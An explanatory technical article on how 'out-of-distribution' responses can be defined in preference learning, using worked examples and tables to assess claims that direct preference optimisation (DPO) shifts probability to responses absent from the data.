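# What counts as an out-of-distribution response in preference learning, in finite and in continuous spaces

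## Preference data and the responses they leave out

Preference learning is a family of methods for adjusting a trained model using comparisons. A paid labeller, or sometimes another model, usually picks the better of two responses to the same request. Developers of language models do this after the model has learned from large text collections and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates demonstrations of good answers. Comparisons are often easier to collect than demonstrations, because a person who could not write a good summary may still recognize the better of two.

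A preference dataset may contain only two labelled responses to a request, out of the vast number a model could produce, and training can change the probability of all of them. Researchers call responses outside the data "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A common criticism of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method of preference learning, is that it makes such responses more likely. Researchers use the term in several ways, and whether the criticism is right depends on the meaning.

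### Where the responses come from

A prompt x is the input to the model, and a response y is its complete output. The model's policy π gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x). A language model builds its response one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, so π(y|x) is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The preference dataset D is a finite list of triples (x, y_w, y_l), each containing a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

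Two other distributions matter and are easy to confuse. The sampling distribution μ(y|x) is the source of the responses that the labellers compared. The reference policy π_ref(y|x) is the model before preference training, usually the SFT model, and the trained model is meant to stay close to it.

In the simplest pipeline, the responses in the preference data are sampled from the reference policy, π_ref. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, begins its outline of the method by drawing two responses from π_ref for every prompt. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) make the same assumption in their analysis in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. But practitioners like to reuse public datasets, whose responses came from someone else's model. If that model is available, Rafailov and colleagues use it as π_ref.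 If it is not, they train a π_ref to give high probability to the chosen responses, which they say helps to mitigate the mismatch between π_ref and the model that produced the data.

A reference policy fitted to the chosen responses can still differ from the distribution of responses in the dataset. Suppose every pair for some prompt contains the same two responses, and labellers choose the first 80% of the time. Each response then makes up half of the dataset's responses to that prompt, but a reference policy that fits the chosen ones exactly gives the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%.

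Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two distributions from the start in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, which is safer. Notation can mislead. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) uses μ for the reference policy, so a formula copied from it means something different.

### From comparisons to a loss

To train on choices one needs an assumption about how labellers choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden number, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

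P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine that prompt's rewards only up to a constant.

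The Bradley–Terry model restricts the preferences it can represent. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Labellers who prefer A to C only 73% of the time still rank the three responses consistently, but they violate the model. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network cannot fix this, because the problem lies in the preferences and not in the policy's capacity. The following discussion assumes that the model holds.

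Given a reward, the aim is a policy that earns a lot of it without moving too far from π_ref. For each prompt the policy should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over responses drawn from π. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The positive number β sets the price of moving away.

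The older route to this goal has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model r_φ, a network that scores responses, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l)) over the dataset. Then the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, normally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the policy towards responses that score well after the penalty. These responses need not resemble the ones that labellers saw. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) lists two approximations that this route relies on, one of which is that the reward model generalises from the collected data to out-of-distribution data sampled by the policy. Rafailov and colleagues defend the KL penalty partly because it keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. However, the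 reward model learned from responses drawn from μ, while the penalty measures distance from π_ref, so the strength of this defence depends on how closely μ and π_ref match.

DPO does without the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given reward r, define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

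The sum Z(x) runs over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective for a single prompt then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_r. So the best policy is π_r, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

The next step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward:

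r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum has too many terms. Fortunately the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_r(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

All that remains is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π_r, and to choose its parameters θ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

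L(θ) = −average over D of log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Training on the loss requires no sampling from the model. The ratios are defined only if π_ref gives both compared responses a positive probability, so Wills and colleagues restrict their setting to cases where it does. Cancelling Z(x) reduces the computation, but it also removes the only term that included responses other than the two being compared.

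### One pair among four responses

In a small example, a prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D. The reference policy π_ref gives each a probability of 0.25, β is 1, and the dataset holds one comparison, in which the labeller chose A over B. The reference probabilities cancel, and the loss is log(1 + π(B)/π(A)), which does not include the probabilities of C and D. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction with three responses. For a general β, its loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

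| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| Probability moved from B to A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.223 |
| A and B only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Mostly C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.223 |

The last three policies have the same loss because each makes A four times as probable as B. In the bottom row, the probability of the response the labeller chose has fallen from 0.25 to 0.04, and C, which nobody has judged, has nine-tenths of the probability. Wills and colleagues note that, in general, both compared responses can lose probability even while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

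Which of these policies training reaches depends on where training starts and how the policy is parameterized, as well as on the loss. In the simplest case, the policy has one free parameter, a logit, for each response, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Then log(π(A)/π(B)) is the logit of A minus the logit of B. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small repeated steps, raises the logit of A, lowers the logit of B by the same amount, and leaves the logits of C and D unchanged.

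The probabilities of C and D still change, because all four must sum to one. When A is four times as probable as B, the policy's probabilities are 0.444, 0.111, 0.222 and 0.222, so C and D have each fallen slightly. If π_ref is instead 0.05, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.20, the same change in the logits gives 0.13, 0.35, 0.26 and 0.26. C and D rise in this case because B's probability falls by more than A's rises.

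A reward model fitted to the same comparison has the same gap. Its loss depends only on r(A) − r(B), so r(C) and r(D) can take any value. If the rewards of A, B and D are 0.69, −0.69 and 0, then rewards of 0 and 3 for C fit the data equally well, but the best policy gives C a probability of 22% under the first and 85% under the second. PPO has no more evidence about C than DPO has, but it adds a stage in which the policy can produce C, and the score and the penalty then both apply. According to Xu and colleagues, the penalty at that stage is what protects PPO.

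### Tabular and neural policies

A tabular policy has a separate logit for each prompt and response. Nobody could build one for language, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. A language model instead computes its probabilities with a network that has far fewer parameters than there are responses. Responses therefore share parameters, and a training step that raises A and lowers B will generally also shift the logits of C and D. This is the second way a comparison can affect responses outside it, and unlike the sum-to-one constraint, it can affect C and D differently.

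Gopalan and colleagues point out that the derivation of DPO assumes a tabular policy. A network may be unable to represent the best policy π_r. DPO then fits the closest reward function that the network can express, and how often each pair occurs in the data determines what counts as close.

In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three probabilities are equal, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so training raises θ. This also lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest true reward.

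In the limiting case of this imbalance, the data contain only comparisons between the first and third responses, in unlimited quantity. With β at 1, the loss is then lowest at θ = 1, where the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The probability of the best response has dropped from a third to 9%, and the average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.85. A tabular policy trained by gradient descent on the same comparisons would have left the best response at 31% and raised the average reward to 2.12. A correct theorem about tabular policies may therefore be a poor guide to a network, so claims about OOD responses need to specify which kind of policy they concern.

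### The question left open

Whether C and D in the four-response example are out-of-distribution depends on the definition. They are if the term means appearing in no preference pair, but not if it means being unlikely under π_ref, which gives each of them a quarter of the probability. And if the sampling distribution μ could just as easily have produced C, then C is missing from the data only by chance, because the sample is very small. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPO is prone to produce a policy that "favors out-of-distribution responses". That conclusion is disputed, and the dispute depends partly on which of these definitions is used.

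When prompts and responses form finite sets, we can at least define each sense of "out-of-distribution" exactly. Much of the theory is limited to this case. Gopalan and colleagues assume finite sets throughout, and the synthetic test in Xu and colleagues' paper has eight prompts and eight responses. Preference learning can also apply to models with continuous outputs, such as images or robot arm movements. The DPO loss itself carries over fairly easily. Wills and colleagues let π(y|x) stand for either a probability or a probability density.

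The term "out-of-distribution" carries over much less well to continuous spaces. Under a density, every response has probability zero, including those in the dataset, and a finite dataset omits all but finitely many responses. Defining out-of-distribution responses as those absent from the data, or those with zero probability, therefore no longer makes a useful distinction. The finite analyses leave open both how their results extend to continuous spaces and what "out-of-distribution" should mean there.

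## Definitions for finite sets of prompts and responses

Take a finite set of prompts and a finite set of responses, and write S(x) for the responses that occur in at least one pair for prompt x, whether chosen or rejected. Researchers who call a response y out-of-distribution may mean any of four things:

- y is unseen for x if it is not in S(x).
- y is unsupported for x if μ(y|x) = 0, so that the sampling distribution could never have produced it.
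- y is improbable for x if μ(y|x) < ε, where ε is a small positive threshold that the analyst picks.
- y is reference-excluded for x if π_ref(y|x) = 0.

Collecting more pairs from the same source can only shrink the set of unseen responses and does not change the other three sets. Replacing the reference policy changes only which responses are reference-excluded.

The example below has two prompts, four responses, and a threshold ε of 0.05. The dataset contains one pair of responses per prompt: A and C for prompt 1, and A and D for prompt 2.

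| Prompt | Response | μ | π_ref | In a pair? | Senses that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.58 | 0.50 | yes | none |
| 1 | B | 0.40 | 0.30 | no | unseen |
| 1 | C | 0.02 | 0.20 | yes | improbable |
| 1 | D | 0 | 0 | no | all four |
| 2 | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | none |
| 2 | B | 0.20 | 0 | no | unseen, reference-excluded |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0.20 | no | unseen, unsupported, improbable |
| 2 | D | 0.30 | 0.30 | yes | none |

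An unsupported response is improbable at every threshold, and it is also unseen because μ never produces it. No other implication between the definitions holds in general, and the table has counterexamples to all but one. Under prompt 1, B is unseen although μ produces it 40% of the time, and C is in the data although μ hardly ever produces it. Under prompt 2, C is unsupported but not reference-excluded, and B is reference-excluded but not unsupported. The table has no counterexample to the implication that a reference-excluded response is unseen, but such a response can appear in a pair if the data came from a source other than π_ref.

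Two more implications hold under common assumptions. The DPO loss is undefined for a pair that contains a reference-excluded response, so if developers can use DPO on a dataset, every reference-excluded response is unseen. If they sampled the data from π_ref, μ equals π_ref, so the unsupported and reference-excluded responses are the same.

### Which sense the papers use

Critics of DPO mostly use "out-of-distribution" to mean responses that are absent from the training data. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide the possible responses to a given prompt into those that the training data cover and the rest. Xu and colleagues also apply the term to responses that the preference dataset does not cover. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives an example with three responses. The data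 contain two contradictory comparisons between the same two responses, and the third response, which appears in neither comparison, is out-of-distribution. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) has the narrowest definition of in-distribution. It defines "in-distribution probability" as π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x), the combined probability of one chosen and one rejected response, and treats every other response as out-of-distribution.

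The examples in these papers often satisfy more than one definition, so it is hard to tell which property matters. In Xu and colleagues' three-response counterexample, the response missing from the data also has probability zero under π_ref. Ma and colleagues run a synthetic test with 20 prompts and 20 responses, and they mask a random share of the 400 combinations to keep them out of the training data. Their highest mask rate, 0.4, removes about 160 combinations. Masking sets μ to zero, so the masked responses are unsupported as well as unseen, and a result about them may not hold for a response that has positive probability under μ but was not sampled.

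Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, define their set by what the distributions can produce. They assume that an offline policy, here μ, generated the responses, and they let the number of comparisons go to infinity. Every response that μ can produce then turns up eventually, so the unseen responses are exactly the unsupported ones. For each prompt they define

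Ω_x = {y : π*(y|x) > 0 and μ(y|x) = 0},

where π* is the policy that maximises the penalised objective for the true reward. The set contains the responses that the optimal policy can produce and the offline policy cannot.

With unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when the model's preference probabilities equal the labellers' true ones for every pair that μ can produce. The ratio between the probabilities of any two such responses is then the same under π_θ as under π*, so on these responses π_θ equals π* multiplied by a constant. Responses in Ω_x appear in no comparison, so their probabilities can take any value, and the constant adjusts to keep the total at one. The data determine π* completely only if Ω_x is empty for every prompt.

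Since π* is π_ref with each response reweighted by a positive factor, both policies give positive probability to the same responses. Ω_x is therefore the set of responses that are unsupported but not reference-excluded. In the table, it is empty for prompt 1 and contains only C for prompt 2. Suppose that A and D have equal rewards under prompt 2 and that labellers compare them an unlimited number of times. Pairs with B must be dropped because π_ref gives B probability zero. Minimizing the loss then fixes the ratio of A's probability to D's at 5 to 3. The probabilities of A, C and D could be 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, but they could also be 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03.

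If the data come from π_ref, Ω_x is empty, so in the simplest pipeline DPO would have no such freedom with unlimited comparisons. Any freedom that remains comes from having too few comparisons, and Xiong and colleagues note that real datasets are always finite.

Researchers use the improbable sense when they treat being out-of-distribution as a matter of degree. Xiong and colleagues do so when they explain why a reward model trained on one policy's responses becomes less reliable as another policy drifts away from those responses. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) describe shifted examples as lying far from the training set or in its "low-density pockets". Low density fits the improbable sense, but none of the four definitions measures distance from the training set.

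### Missing by chance

Suppose μ(y|x) is 0.01 and the dataset has 50 pairs for x, whose 100 responses are independent draws from μ. The probability that y is not among them is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Getting this probability below 5% takes 150 pairs. In the table, B has a probability of 0.40 under prompt 1, and a single pair drawn for that prompt has a 36% chance of not including it.

If y does not occur in 100 draws from μ(·|x), we can conclude with 95% confidence that μ(y|x) is below about 0.03, because a more probable response would have appeared at least 95% of the time. With n draws, the bound is roughly 3/n. It shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so a large sample can show that y is improbable but not that it is unsupported.

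Any one unseen response may hardly matter, but together they can hold a lot of probability. Statisticians call this total the missing mass:

M(x) = Σ μ(y|x), summed over the responses y that are not in S(x).

It is also the probability that the next draw from μ will be a response not in the dataset. Work on estimating it goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

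The Good–Turing estimate is the number of responses that occur exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If we set one draw aside, its response is absent from the other draws exactly when it occurs once in the whole sample. The share of such draws therefore estimates how often a further draw gives a new response.

The estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite a proof that, with high probability, the estimate's error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of draws, n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 100 draws, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.08.

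If a sampler gives one stock answer half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,000 other responses, about 48 responses will have occurred exactly once after 100 draws, so the estimate of the missing mass is 48%. The true missing mass is also about 48% on average. All 1,000 responses are supported, but each has a 95% chance of being absent from the data.

Estimating μ by the frequencies in the dataset would put the missing mass at zero because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) points out, this estimator spreads all the probability over the observed elements. Treating unseen responses as unsupported is the same error.

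The missing mass is also a baseline for judging how much probability a trained policy puts on unseen responses. In the example, the sampler that generated the data puts 48% of its probability on them, so a policy that does the same is no worse than the sampler by this measure. Criticizing a policy for putting probability on unseen responses is justified only if its share is well above the missing mass or if it picks worse unseen responses than the sampler would.

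### Finite but vast sets of text

With a limit on length, the possible text responses form a finite set, so all four definitions apply to language models without changes. But they make only coarse distinctions between responses. If a dataset has one pair per prompt, two responses to each prompt are seen and all the others are labeled unseen, whether they are a perfect answer, a clumsy rewording of it or a string of random characters.

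The missing mass is then close to one. A sampler that almost never repeats a long response will produce an unseen response on almost every draw, and so will the reference policy before any preference training. *Rethinking DPO* tracks the logarithm of its in-distribution probability during training and finds that DPO lowers it. The paper correctly concludes that out-of-distribution responses must have gained probability, but for long responses the gain may be tiny. If the chosen and rejected responses start with a combined probability of e^(−100), the other responses can gain at most e^(−100).

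The reference-excluded sense has the opposite problem, because usually no response meets it. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, and Kalai and Vempala say that language models commonly give every string a positive probability. If the responses in the data were sampled from such a model without restriction, no response is unsupported either, and Ω_x is empty.

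Developers often sample with a cutoff that discards the least likely tokens at each step, which makes any response containing a discarded token unsupported. The reference policy's probabilities in the DPO loss normally come from the full softmax, so that response still has positive probability under π_ref and falls into Ω_x. If people wrote some of the responses, nobody knows μ, so nobody can say which responses are unsupported.

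The remaining sense, improbable, can at least vary between responses, but a fixed threshold ε mostly sorts them by length. A response of 100 tokens that each have probability 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.00003, and one of 500 such tokens has about 10^(−23). Averaging the log-probability per token instead can hide a serious mistake. If 99 tokens have probability 0.9 and one absurd token has probability 0.000001, the average is the same as for a response in which every token has probability 0.785.

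### A full stop, another prompt, a rejected response

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the only pair has "Canberra" chosen over "Sydney". The response "Canberra." with a full stop is unseen. If a policy moves all its probability from "Canberra" to "Canberra.", it gives only unseen responses, but the change would not matter to users. So the share of probability on unseen responses can't measure harm by itself. *Rethinking DPO* has the same difficulty. It says that the fall in probability likely extends to responses that resemble the chosen and rejected ones. Those similar responses are out-of-distribution by its own definition, so some out-of-distribution responses lose probability while others gain it.

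One remedy is to group responses that mean the same thing and apply the definitions to the groups. A group counts as seen if any of its members has been seen, and its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. In their work on false statements by language models, Kalai and Vempala similarly consider the probabilities of pieces of information rather than strings, because any fact can be worded in many ways. If the 1,000 rarer responses in the sampler example are really ten answers with 100 wordings each, grouping them lowers the expected missing mass after 100 draws from 48% to 0.3%.

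It is hard to decide which differences to ignore when grouping responses, especially differences in tone rather than, say, a full stop. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses sets of four responses that differ in style. One set defines armed robbery and includes a terse, formal definition and a long, casual one. Grouping by content would merge these two, although labellers may care a great deal about the difference. A safe grouping would merge only responses that labellers value equally, which requires knowing at least part of the reward function.

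Another remedy is to grade responses by how much they differ from the data. In one test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, and counted a higher rate of change as further out-of-distribution. They do not claim that such changes resemble any real shift. The unseen definition does not distinguish a response with one changed word from complete gibberish, but the reward model's calibration depended on the amount of change. With slight changes, its accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. With heavy changes, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on unchanged responses.

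The label also depends on the prompt. In the table, D has all four properties under prompt 1 and none under prompt 2. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) warns that DPO's loss permits policies that put all their probability on "generations outside the training set". This phrase doesn't mention the prompt. Read literally, it leaves out D even as a response to prompt 1, because D appears in the training set with prompt 2.

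The stricter, prompt-by-prompt reading is safer. For a tabular policy, a comparison under prompt 2 provides no information about prompt 1. A neural network does generalize from one prompt to another, but it may do so incorrectly. For *RMGAP*, a language model received all four responses in a set and wrote a separate prompt for each, designed to make that response the preferred one. A response that is best under its own prompt is then the wrong choice under the other three. Winning a comparison under one prompt is therefore weak evidence about a response's reward under another.

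A response that appears only as the rejected one still counts as seen. A policy can therefore produce only seen responses and still be bad, for example by always answering "Sydney", the rejected response in the only pair in the data. A tabular π_ref that fits the chosen responses exactly gives "Sydney" probability zero. "Sydney" is then both seen and reference-excluded, and the DPO loss is undefined for that pair. A softmax avoids the exact zero, although the probability may become very small. There may also be no chain of comparisons linking two seen responses, in which case the data do not rank one against the other.

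### Out-of-distribution prompts

All four definitions take the prompt as given, but the prompt may itself be unfamiliar. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) models preference data with three distributions. The prompt comes from a distribution μ, two responses come independently from a policy given that prompt, and the label comes from a distribution that describes the labellers. Any of these distributions can differ between training and use.

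If a prompt occurs in no triple, S(x) is empty and every response to it is unseen, including excellent ones. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that asks for the names of fifteen elves from an invented place and may have no factual answer. Calling the answer out-of-distribution would be misleading, because the problem is with the prompt. We should check that the data contain the prompt before asking whether a response is unseen.

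Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) define prompt shift and response shift separately in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. In a prompt shift, the test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts. In a response shift, the distribution of prompts stays the same, but the responses come from a different distribution. To test a prompt shift, they trained on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers. To test a response shift, they kept the prompts from their usual validation set and had two versions of another model, Llama 3 8B, write new responses. Under both shifts, the reward implicit in a DPO policy, β log(π_θ/π_ref), picked the preferred response less often than a separately trained reward model did.

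The two shifts can have different effects. LeVine and colleagues studied a reward model whose training data included English summaries. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

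Translating the responses caused a drop of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2 for translating the prompts. A mismatch between the two languages can't explain this gap, because both middle rows have one. But the result comes from a single reward model, and machine translation may obscure the quality differences that labellers noticed in the English summaries.

In both studies, "out-of-distribution" describes a whole test set whose source has changed. The researchers compare it with held-out examples from the original source, which they call in-distribution. If those prompts are absent from the training data, as is usual for a held-out set, every response to them is unseen, so "out-of-distribution" can't mean unseen here. The term also doesn't indicate whether any particular response could have come from μ.

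Recent papers apply the term to even broader changes. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), an out-of-distribution test uses a different preference dataset, with its own prompts, response styles and annotation rules. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) propose a version of DPO for out-of-distribution preferences and consider shifts between groups, between prompts and in the preferences themselves. A shift in preferences can change which response people prefer without changing any prompt or response, so it could affect even "Canberra" and "Sydney", which were both seen. A method could resist such shifts without keeping probability off unseen responses, or the reverse.

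## Does DPO favour out-of-distribution responses?

Xu and colleagues argue against DPO with a theorem, a counterexample with three responses and a small simulation. Ma and colleagues reply that part of this argument is false. The two groups are mostly describing different things. Xu and colleagues consider every policy that minimises the DPO loss, whereas Ma and colleagues consider the policy that training reaches when it starts from π_ref. Both can be right, because a loss can have minimisers that gradient descent never reaches.

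### What the loss permits

Xu and colleagues write Π_PPO for the set of policies that can result from fitting a reward model to the dataset as well as possible and then maximising the penalised objective exactly. They write Π_DPO for the policies that minimise the DPO loss. They prove that Π_PPO is a proper subset of Π_DPO, so some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. Any policy π implies a reward, β log(π/π_ref), and the policy's DPO loss is the reward model's loss for that reward. PPO's solution for a best-fitting reward implies that same reward, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons, so it also minimises the DPO loss. This holds even when the reward is flawed and leads PPO to a bad policy.

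Xu and colleagues give an example in which DPO can favour an out-of-distribution response but PPO cannot. The reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss is zero whenever the second response has probability zero and the first does not, so a policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises it. PPO multiplies the third response's reference probability of zero by a finite factor, so that probability stays at zero and the solution is 1, 0 and 0.

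The counterexample depends on π_ref giving a response zero probability. Suppose instead that π_ref gives every response a positive probability, and that labellers disagree often enough for the best-fitting reward differences to be finite. Then any DPO minimiser that also gives every response a positive probability implies a finite reward that fits the data as well as any other. The reward model could have learned that reward, and PPO would then return the same policy. The only DPO minimisers that PPO cannot return are those that give some unseen response a probability of exactly zero, and these do not favour that response.

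The earlier example with four equally likely responses shows that the theorem gives PPO little protection against favouring out-of-distribution responses. If labellers prefer A to B 80% of the time and β is 1, the policy that gives C 90% of the probability minimises the DPO loss. Rewards of −1.83, −3.22, 1.28 and −1.61 for A, B, C and D also fit the comparisons perfectly, and PPO with these rewards produces the same policy.

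PPO does have a safeguard, but it is weaker than the theorem suggests. If a reward model's scores for a prompt all lie within a range of width R, PPO cannot multiply any response's probability by more than e^(R/β). When R is 2, this limit is a factor of 7.4 if β is 1, but about 485 million if β is 0.1. The safeguard therefore works only if β is fairly large or the reward model is accurate on the responses PPO generates.

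*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* gives a result that does not require a reference-excluded response. It assumes that no response appears in more than one pair, that every response has its own parameter, and that π_ref gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The loss then splits into one term per pair, −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Each term shrinks as Δ grows, so the loss reaches its lower bound only in the limit, where every rejected response has probability zero and every chosen one keeps a positive probability.

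The chosen responses need only some positive probability, so they could share 0.1% while the other 99.9% goes to responses that no labeller saw. Changing β doesn't help, because it affects only how fast training approaches the limit. The paper argues that these assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because datasets usually have only one or a few judgements per pair while models have billions of parameters.

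However, the same set of minimisers includes policies that put all their probability on the chosen responses, and under the paper's assumptions gradient descent moves towards one of these. It raises every chosen logit without limit, lowers every rejected one and leaves the rest unchanged, so the total probability of the unseen responses tends to zero. The result therefore shows only that the loss doesn't rule out a bad policy, not that training finds one.

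Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, explain in another way why the loss is so permissive. They replace the KL penalty with a sum over only the responses in the data:

E[r(x, y)] − β Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), summed over y in S(x).

On those responses, the best policy's log-ratio to π_ref still equals r/β plus a constant, so the usual derivation leads to the same DPO loss. The loss is therefore compatible with both a penalty on the whole distribution and one that ignores every unseen response.

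These two objectives can have very different solutions. In the four-response example, let the rewards of A and B be 0.69 and −0.69, the rewards of C and D be zero, and β be 1. Under the full penalty, C and D together get 44% of the probability. Under the restricted penalty they get 77%, and A falls from its reference probability of 25% to 18%, although it has the highest reward of the four. Both solutions make A four times as probable as B, so they have the same DPO loss. Asadi and colleagues also prove that under the restricted penalty, a seen response keeps at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability if its reward is no higher than that of the best unseen response.

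Yet when they trained a language model with DPO, larger values of β did keep it closer to π_ref, as measured on the model's own samples. They explain that DPO provides little incentive to move probability to responses very unlike those in the data. If so, the model stays close to π_ref because of the training process, which an analysis of minimisers leaves out.

### Where training goes

Ma and colleagues analyse training one update at a time. They assume that the gradients of different logits have similar lengths and are nearly orthogonal, which makes the model behave much like a tabular policy. With β at 1, one pass over the data changes the probability of a response y by

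γ π(y) (v(y) − Σ v(y′) π(y′)),

where γ is a small positive constant and the sum runs over all responses. The number v(y) is the net push on y's logit. Wins add to it and losses subtract from it, and a comparison counts for less if the model already predicts its outcome with confidence. The sum keeps the total probability at one.

The change is a multiple of π(y), so it is zero when π(y) is zero. Training starts at π_ref, so if a response is absent from the data and π_ref gives it probability zero, DPO leaves it at zero. Ma and colleagues prove this as their Theorem 6 and conclude that Xu and colleagues were wrong to say that DPO does not guarantee it.

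The policy of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the loss, but gradient descent from a reference policy of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 does not reach it. Ma and colleagues better describe what would happen in training, so the counterexample is poor evidence about trained models.

But their theorem isn't very reassuring either, because it applies only to reference-excluded responses, and an ordinary language model has none, since its softmax gives every response a nonzero probability. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a response with a probability of one in a million. If the bracket in the update rule, times γ, were 0.1 at every pass, that response's probability would grow by 10% each time and be 100,000 times as high after about 121 passes.

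Under the tabular assumption, an unseen response can't sustain such growth for long. Its v(y) is zero because it never wins or loses, so only the sum affects it. With a single pair, the two responses have v of equal size and opposite sign, and the sum is proportional to π(y_w) − π(y_l). The unseen responses therefore gain probability exactly as long as the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one.

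### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a tabular policy starts by giving the chosen response a probability of 0.2, the rejected response 0.4 and all unseen responses together 0.4. Training raises the chosen logit by δ and lowers the rejected logit by δ. The total share of the unseen responses is then

0.4 / (0.2 e^δ + 0.4 e^(−δ) + 0.4).

| δ | Chosen | Rejected | Unseen | Unseen, if chosen starts at 0.4 and rejected at 0.2 |
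|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.35 | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 | 0.361 |
| 0.69 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.135 | 0.367 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.028 | 0.207 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.905 | 0.004 | 0.090 | 0.047 |

The unseen share peaks at 0.414, when the chosen and rejected responses are equally probable. It returns to 0.4 once their probabilities have swapped, and keeps falling after that. If the chosen response starts out more probable than the rejected one, as in the last column, the unseen share falls from the first step.

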